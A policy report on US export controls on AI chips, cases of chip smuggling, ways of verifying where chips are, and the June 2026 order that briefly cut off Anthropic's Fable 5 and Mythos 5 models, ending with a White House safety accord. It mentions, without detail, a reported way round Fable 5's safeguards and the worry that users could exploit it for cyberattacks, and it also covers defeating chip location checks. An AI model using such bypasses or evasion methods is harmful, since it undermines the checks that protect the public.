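Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. Without proving intent, BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a company from receiving American exports.

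The civil penalty should deter most established companies. A seller that makes a 20% profit on a $100 million shipment gains $20 million and risks a maximum fine of $200 million, so a 10% chance of that fine cancels the gain. The penalty does much less to deter a shell company with no assets, whose owners can close it and start another. The threat of prison matters more to those owners, if American police can reach them.

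### How often the rules have changed

| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools for China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Lower performance limits, and controls on Chinese companies' purchases in third countries | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licences worldwide, and a control on some model weights | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China | Tighter |
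| May 2025 | Announcement that BIS will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Promise to grant licences for the H20 | Looser |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers | Looser |
| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips remotely, and formal end of the Diffusion Rule | Mostly tighter |

The early changes mostly closed gaps in the rules. After the first controls, Nvidia sold China the H800, which stayed within the limits because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s. BIS restricted the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits.

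The changes of 2025 are harder to explain as one policy. In April the government restricted the H20, whose TPP is about 2,400. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By December President Trump was willing to let China buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) quotes him as saying that 25% would go to the United States. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that the United States would lift its restrictions in exchange for money.

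By 11 May, BIS had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, according to licensing records cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Pentagon now lists both companies as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said that it had stopped H200 shipments to China.

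In its last days, the Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule to sort countries into tiers and control how many chips each could buy. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the rule remained binding for another eighteen months, so exporters who ignored it were relying on a public assurance. BIS removed it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS also removed the control on model weights, five months after the government had used export law to cut off access to two Anthropic models.

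#### Why this gives others little assurance

No one can veto a change to the controls. Congress exempted export rules from most of the rulemaking procedure that other federal agencies must follow, so BIS can put a rule into force before asking for comments, as it did in November 2026. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not fully control the rules either. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as evidence that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

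China cannot count on being allowed to buy next year the chips it can buy today, so it has reason to build its own even when the United States loosens its rules. An American promise to relax controls in return for Chinese restraint on AI would be hard to believe for the same reason. Allies have a similar problem, because a data centre takes years to plan and pay for, and the rules can change in that time. In under two years, Malaysia faced a licence requirement under the Diffusion Rule, then none that BIS would enforce, then a new one.

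### Smuggling cases and the scale of diversion

The largest case so far concerns servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. Federal prosecutors in New York filed a sealed indictment against Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun on 17 March 2026, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the allegations by the trade publication Converge Digest. The alleged scheme involved about $2.5 billion of server purchases in 2024 and 2025, of which some $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. The defendants allegedly staged inspections and used thousands of dummy servers to mislead the company's compliance staff and US officials. Super Micro is not a defendant, and Chang was a fugitive when the Department of Justice announced the charges in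 *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

In a smaller case in Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling offences in October 2025. The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* values the H100 and H200 chips that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at $160 million or more. At about $30,000 each, that would be a little over 5,000 chips. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. In a related complaint, prosecutors allege that workers in US warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", before the chips went abroad as generic computer parts.

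Prosecutors announced Hsu's plea in the same week that Trump said China could buy the H200, a contrast the news site CyberScoop pointed out. Licensed sales and smuggling are legally quite different, but it is harder to convince a jury, or a foreign police force, that a chip is too dangerous for China when the president is letting China buy it in return for a share of the price.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China in the previous year, with a median of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving. Prosecution counts don't show this either, because a rise could mean more smuggling or better detection. Senator Mike Rounds's office says that reports have identified at least eight Chinese networks with transactions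 above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

BIS is small for this job. In fiscal year 2024 it had a budget of about $191 million and more than 500 staff, who also handled every other product the agency regulates. The servers that allegedly reached China in those few weeks of 2025 were worth more than twice that budget. Congress has since given the agency more money.

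Its independence has also been questioned. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case moved to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce restricted exports to Megaspeed only in November 2026, about a year later.

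### Chips rented from abroad

A rule about chip shipments may not apply to a company that rents computing power, because the company receives no chips. The 2023 controls barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention renting. BIS had also advised that its rules did not cover computing services as such. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and Chinese companies appeared free to rent chips there that they could not buy in China.

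The November 2026 rule requires suppliers to get a licence before supplying chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies from the embargoed countries or Macau. That is the capacity of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A supplier that cannot get enough information about the data centre's customers must assume that the data centre will exceed this limit. An operator that starts serving Chinese companies later needs a licence too, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

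The limit still leaves room for large training runs. At 40% utilisation, 750 such chips perform about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. In about four months, they could perform the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to train V3. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take just over a year. A Chinese company could also rent smaller amounts of compute from several unconnected operators, but combining it for one training run would be slow and might make the operators' sites "linked data centers", whose capacity the rule adds together.

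The rule also adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. BIS also deliberately left out systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

BIS may have gone beyond its legal powers with this rule. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to cloud services, which suggests it thought it needed the extra authority. The bill has not become law, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS can impose all of the rule without it. A data centre operator with enough at stake might therefore challenge the rule in court.

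BIS's new claims about its 2023 controls are more damaging to trust. It says those controls already required a supplier to get a licence if a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely, and it has invited companies in breach to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". Companies that relied on the agency's own advice may now be penalised for doing so, and they will presumably be slower to rely on its next reassurance.

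### Checking where a chip is

Enforcing export controls requires knowing where chips are after they are sold. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls themselves provide no way to find out. A serial number on an invoice shows only where a chip was supposed to go, and the Super Micro indictment suggests that a smuggler could easily fool an inspector who counts boxes.

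One proposed method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server, d, cannot exceed

**d ≤ c × t / 2**

where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, and t is the time between sending the number and receiving the answer. The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways. Each millisecond therefore allows at most 150 km. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the real distance is usually smaller.

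If a chip's answer reaches a server in Singapore after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The main island of Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. A smuggler could not make the chip seem closer by sending the message through another computer, because the detour would add time. Using several servers narrows the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

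A slow response is weak evidence of where a chip is. If the response takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 km from the server, a range that includes much of China, but it could also be next door on a congested network. A chip that never responds might be in Shenzhen, switched off, or in a facility that its owner keeps off the internet for security. Investigators would need staff to follow up each of these cases.

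The method also locates the key rather than the chip, so a smuggler who extracted the key could put it in a small device near the server and move the chip anywhere. Location checks also do nothing about renting, since a customer in Beijing may be using a chip that is verifiably in Malaysia. They would be most useful against bulk smuggling of the kind prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, because a dummy server has no key to sign with.

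Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking chips is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster recalled Nvidia's staff telling him, "yeah, of course we can do this," though they put nothing in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can report chips' locations for government audits. Nvidia can drop that requirement at any time unless a law demands it.

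### Bills before Congress in late 2026

By early December, Congress was close to writing some of these controls into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. None of the bills was law yet. The administration's H200 approvals and a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed strengthened the push.

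The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of verifying that exported AI chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. In March, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that gave Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not make location tracking compulsory, and Commerce could waive parts of it to protect American competitiveness. Periodic inspections would also be an accepted form of verification. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, or the owner can move the evidence first. The objection is sound, though Rehman disclaims any legal expertise.

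The AI Overwatch Act would restrict both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to those chips. Accounts of its latest text differ. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban, while Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The difference matters because if an 18-month ban began at the end of 2026 and then lapsed, Trump would regain his discretion over sales in mid-2028, while still in office.

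An earlier version, which the same committee approved in January by 42 votes to 2, also let Congress block a licence by joint resolution. But a president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale that he wanted.

The third bill, the Match Act, covers the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands, home of the toolmaker ASML, and then apply US controls to foreign companies. A separate whistleblower bill, which has passed the Senate, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information. This could raise the chance of detecting violations at little cost to BIS.

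### The case for the controls and the case against

Supporters of the controls regard advanced chips as military goods. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told colleagues the issue was "the future of military warfare." In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule as protection for America's lead. Advanced chips are also easier to control than algorithms or published weights, because few companies can make them.

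Smuggling shows that some chips get past the controls. But the controls are probably still a real constraint on Chinese buyers, who would hardly pay middlemen to risk prison if Chinese chips were just as good and plentiful.

Critics, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have argued that cutting China off gives it a reason and a protected market to develop its own chips. The fate of the H200 licences may support this argument, because if Beijing discouraged purchases to help Chinese chipmakers, Washington can no longer undo this effect simply by relaxing the rules. DeepSeek's success with the H800 also suggests that efficiency can partly make up for weaker chips. The controls also affect companies in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil that have no quarrel with the United States.

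David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, opposed the January bill for another reason, endorsing a post complaining that it would handicap the president's ability to position the United States against China. He was right that a president who cannot lift a ban cannot trade it for anything. But Beijing has little reason to give anything up for a concession that the next president, or the same one a few months later, could reverse with a new rule.

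## The June 2026 US order cutting off access to two Anthropic models

The law behind the chip controls also gave the US government a way to switch off AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used that law against Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private and sells access to them over the internet. Its two newest models went offline worldwide within hours of a letter from the commerce secretary, and the public could not use either for almost three weeks. No court ruled on whether the letter was lawful.

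### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but automated filters blocked requests that looked dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

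At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to Bloomberg's account of the letter, republished by News Times (2026), Anthropic would from then on need an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Officials feared that people, possibly including foreign military intelligence services, could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks.

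"Foreign national" covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick's order did not bar Americans from using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

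Two weeks later, Lutnick partly lifted the order. His letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 institutions were approved, all of them American. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time." The restrictions on Fable 5 remained in place.

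On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, citing undertakings that Anthropic had given.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small group of vetted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, with other partners to follow |

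Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to anyone, but it wrote in its post of 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to restore access for its other partners, including those abroad. The government therefore still had an informal say over who got the model after the licence requirement ended.

### What each side said had happened

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that a partner both sides trusted had shown officials a serious weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that it had reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort when Anthropic refused. He also said the administration hoped to lift the control as soon as Anthropic had dealt with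 the problem (InfoQ, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had indeed resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, the company complained that Lutnick's letter contained no details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It regarded the weakness as narrow and found that other companies' models could do the same things without users having to bypass a safeguard. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed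 an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Outsiders had little evidence for judging how serious the problem was. Anthropic's comparison with other models came from its own tests, and it had an obvious interest in the result. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, considered its safeguards extremely strong, but this too is Anthropic's account. Twelve days after the order, the government had still not publicly explained its concern. Anthropic later trained a new filter that it said stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. Commerce then lifted the control. These events are equally consistent with Anthropic fixing a serious problem and with the filter giving both sides a way out of a dispute over a minor one.

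Many people suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' similarly capable models. Still, the researchers who found the weakness worked for Amazon, which had little to gain from inventing a reason to shut the models down because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power.

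The underlying disagreement was about what should trigger a control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches. A government can restrict a model only when it adds materially to what an adversary could already do with other tools, which would make controls rare. Or it can restrict any model that has a sensitive capability, even if other available models have it too, which would cover nearly every advanced model. Anthropic's defence works only under the first approach. Hoefer thinks the second is easier to administer, because officials don't need to know what every rival model can do, and he suspects that agencies will gradually adopt it for that reason. Lutnick's letter did not make clear which approach the government was using.

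### The legal mechanism

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to require licences for exports of civilian technology that could have military uses. BIS administers the department's detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Normally a company looks up its product on a published list to find out whether it needs a licence.

BIS can require a licence without using the list by privately sending a company an "is informed" letter, which specifies the transactions that now need one. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public notice or comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers, mostly in China, and that a public rule often follows. The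 letter to Anthropic was the first to cover all foreign nationals worldwide.

The order could apply to foreigners inside the United States because of a doctrine called the deemed export. If an engineer in California shows controlled technical plans to a French colleague there, the regulations treat the disclosure as an export to France, because the colleague could take the knowledge home. For this reason, companies that make advanced chips or aircraft parts have long needed licences for some of their foreign employees.

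Lutnick cited two provisions, and neither fits the order comfortably.

The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will go to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Canada and Britain are not on the list, but Lutnick's order also covered Canadians and Britons. Commerce could answer that an item can be diverted through any country, and that an online account in London may belong to someone in Moscow. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public evidence gave BIS some basis for seeing a risk, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

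The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It isn't limited to particular countries, so it could apply where the first provision doesn't. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. Four members of the House, two from each party, doubted that Commerce had used it properly. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick whether he had carried out the interagency consultation and public notice that, in their reading, the same section requires. They also asked what evidence he had relied on, whether Anthropic had been free to respond to it first, and who would decide when access could be restored.

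### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Both provisions give Commerce power over exports. If a foreigner who types a question to a model and reads the reply has not received an export, neither provision lets Commerce restrict that access.

Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States access counts as an export only if it "releases" technology or source code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that using Fable 5 releases neither, because the user never sees the weights, the design of the network or any code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology has not been revealed. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS took the view that using software remotely is not an export. All three were still on the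 BIS website in June 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January, also implies that BIS lacked the power to control remote access.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, makes a better case for the government than the government did. His argument concerns the model's answers rather than the model itself. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item. If a model writes out such information for a foreign user, the user has certainly received it. If an American engineer had emailed the same text abroad, the email would have been an export, and it is hard to see why the result should be different when a machine writes the text.

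This argument supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. Most people ask Fable 5 about ordinary code, contracts or homework, and no export rule covers the replies. To justify banning all replies, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, which was the fact in dispute. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter imposed the requirement on the models rather than on any category of answer, and that answers nobody has yet asked for are at most potential access. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not name any controlled item that the models would help someone build.

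The government also has an argument based on distillation. A foreign laboratory that collected enough of Fable 5's answers could train its own model to imitate them without obtaining the weights. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this. Harvard Law Review replies by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which people mostly can't. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. Harvard Law Review argues that if the possibility of laborious extraction does not make object code a release, it should not make a chatbot's reply one either.

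The comparison is good, but it doesn't remove the worry. Distillation takes a huge number of questions, so a rule aimed at customers who send millions of them might be defensible, but that rule wouldn't apply to an ordinary user such as a paralegal in Toronto.

As Rozenshtein says, the model weights are the easiest thing to control as technology. But customers never receive them, so a control on the weights would apply only to Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them directly. It might also have kept some of the researchers who could fix the safeguards away from the model.

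Anthropic had a possible defence because the regulations do not apply to published software. A Harvard Law Review essay calls this exception plausible here, but it looks weaker than the other arguments because Anthropic had offered the public a service without releasing the software. The essay also considers whether the Treasury could have used sanctions law, under which it already bars Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia. It concludes that sanctions law would have been an even shakier basis for the order, partly because Congress has forbidden the president to use that law against "informational materials."

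Together, these arguments give Commerce a reasonable claim to control the weights and some answers, but a weak claim to control all access by any foreigner.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic, which was already suing the administration over the Pentagon's blacklisting, objected to the export order but obeyed it and did not sue. One of its customers went to court over the order instead.

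Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that sells drafting and case-management tools to lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its software developers were Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential." Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and the sanctions statute allow, and that it broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets the procedures federal agencies must follow.

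The last claim faced an obstacle because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review. Legion would probably have had to persuade the judge that Lutnick had acted outside his powers altogether, or against the Constitution. The central question would then have been whether access is an export.

No judge ruled on the order. Commerce withdrew it a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. American courts sometimes continue with a case if the defendant could easily repeat what it did, and Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to do so. But a small company that has its tools back has little reason to keep paying lawyers. Legion's chief executive, Arthur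 Rothrock, had sued partly to challenge the precedent. Nobody has answered his question, reported in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, about what would stop the government from treating OpenAI or any other developer the same way.

This pattern could easily recur. An order that lasts eighteen days can do a great deal of damage and end before a court hears argument on it.

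### Why Anthropic obeyed within hours

Three months after its powers over AI developers began, the European Commission was still sending out questions, while Lutnick got full compliance with the US order on a Friday evening. Most of the reasons he could do this had little to do with the strength of his legal case.

He had to deal with only one company. A chip passes through dealers, freight agents and warehouses in several countries, any of which may lie about where it is going, whereas Anthropic alone decided who could use Fable 5. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could also end everyone's access from its own servers without asking customers to return or delete anything. The chance of detecting a breach was close to 100%, because anybody with a foreign passport and an account could have logged in to check whether the model still worked.

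Anthropic also risked heavy penalties if it defied the order. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties," Reuters reported. It's unclear how Commerce would count violations by an online service, but if each foreign user counted as one, at $300,000 each, serving 1,000 of them could bring $300 million in civil penalties, and serving 10,000 could bring $3 billion. By complying, Anthropic stood to lose a few weeks of sales of two products. It was also preparing to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and as Bove points out, an open fight with the government could have upset those plans.

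Finally, the government did not have to hear from Anthropic before the order took effect. The company could have challenged the order in court, but until the court ruled, it would have had to either comply or defy the order and risk losing the case.

The same features made the order clumsy. Even a hearing of a day or two might have revealed that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so an order aimed at foreigners would also cut off Americans. It might also have preserved access for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and was evaluating these two when it was cut off. The experts who signed the open letter wanted the models back for defensive work, and some of the people the order shut out were working to reduce the danger that worried officials.

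### What an order like this cannot reach

Lutnick could cut off Fable 5 because its weights had never left Anthropic's control. If Anthropic had published them, he could at most have ordered the company to take down the download page, and the exception for published software might have prevented even that. Existing copies would have kept running on other people's machines. A licence requirement also wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the weights, because they wouldn't apply for a licence.

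The order also bound only companies within reach of American law. Anthropic found in its tests that several other models could reproduce what had alarmed the government, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Commerce cannot switch that model off in China. If Anthropic's tests were sound, an adversary who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have switched to another model the same evening.

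That argument is limited because Anthropic's tests covered only the findings in Amazon's report. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5, without Fable 5's safeguards, is better at offensive cyber work than any other model. An order that kept Mythos 5 from a hostile intelligence service would therefore have denied that service a capability that Kimi could not replace, at least until Chinese developers caught up.

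The best case for acting early is Hoefer's argument that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. The government's power over a model is greatest when the model is new, hosted by one company and ahead of its rivals. All three conditions tend to weaken with time. Officials therefore have a reason to act before they have proof, but doing so makes mistakes likely.

### The undertakings of 30 June

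Lutnick's letter of 30 June referred to several commitments by Anthropic. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), the company agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

Anthropic published a longer list in its own words:

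- It would give government partners early access to certain models and their safeguards, with staff to help test them.
- It would quickly tell the government about serious ways round its safeguards and about patterns of misuse, and share the fixes for testing.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

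The two versions overlap but don't quite match. In Anthropic's version, early access applies to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Someone has to decide which models qualify, and the company will usually know first. Baran's account of the government's letter has no such limit on the release protocols. The list also has no deadlines or minimum amount of computing power, so it would often be hard to prove that Anthropic had fallen short.

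Even so, these promises are more enforceable than most company pledges, because Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks them. Anthropic has seen how quickly that can happen. But Commerce also reserved the right to do so if "circumstances change," so it could act even if Anthropic kept every promise. This weakens the deterrent, since a penalty deters a breach only to the extent that keeping the promise avoids it. Anthropic's safest course is therefore to stay on good terms with the administration generally, rather than only to carry out the four undertakings.

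Commerce promised nothing in return. It set no test to be met before another order, set no notice period, and gave Anthropic no right to see the evidence. Schelling's remark about the power to make a promise applies here, because Commerce kept full discretion and so gave Anthropic and its customers nothing they could hold it to.

The episode probably affected other developers too. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another company limited its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. The company called this a short-term step. It complied without receiving a letter, but it had just seen the effect of the one sent to Anthropic.

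### What customers and foreign governments can rely on

Legion's contract entitled it to use Fable 5, but a supplier can't provide a service that its government has forbidden. American customers could at least go to court or write to their members of Congress. A hospital in Germany or a ministry in Kenya could do neither, and it would have been among the last to regain access, since every organisation on the list of 26 June was American.

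Lutnick's order made no exception for close allies, and Britain's AI Security Institute lost access on 12 June along with everyone else. This is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's offer in New Delhi four months earlier, when he urged other countries to build on American AI instead of setting up global rules for it. Just Security found the order a remarkable contrast with the administration's earlier boasts about removing restrictions on AI exports.

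Customers lost less than the headlines suggested because Anthropic's older models kept working. A company that had designed its software to fall back on one of them could keep operating, with poorer answers, for the eighteen days. It is sensible to keep such a fallback, preferably from a supplier in another country or as published weights on one's own machines. The US government cannot switch off a local copy. A local copy will usually be less capable than the best hosted model, and its owner has to pay for the hardware and keep it secure, so most customers will want it only as a reserve. That reserve seems well worth the money for a government running a tax system or a power grid.

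Commercial interest is probably the best protection that foreign users have. Rozenshtein thought both sides wanted a quick settlement, the government because a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. This concern may explain why the order lasted only eighteen days, but it did not prevent the order, and it would matter less in a war or after a serious attack.

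A statute could be firmer. Days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model based on an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write meaningful standards and a defined process. Commerce could also do part of this without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish the technical features that make a model a concern and put such models in a temporary category on the control list, so that every developer could see in advance which models would be controlled.

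Commerce does not appear to have done so. The November 2026 rule on remote access covers chips, and the control on model weights it removed would not have covered customers who only used a hosted model. Anthropic released successors to both models in September, with Fable 5.1 open to the public and Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Developers still have no published standard for judging, before a release, whether they can expect a letter.

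## Company pledges and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, three months after the Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to check their most advanced systems and let outsiders check them too. Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had made more specific promises about outside evaluators. No regulator enforces any of these pledges.

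### What the companies signed

Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to set up four "layers of controls and audits":

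- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks that the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

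The accord leaves most of the important choices to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company can therefore pick its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor sees. None of the four layers requires the auditor to publish anything.

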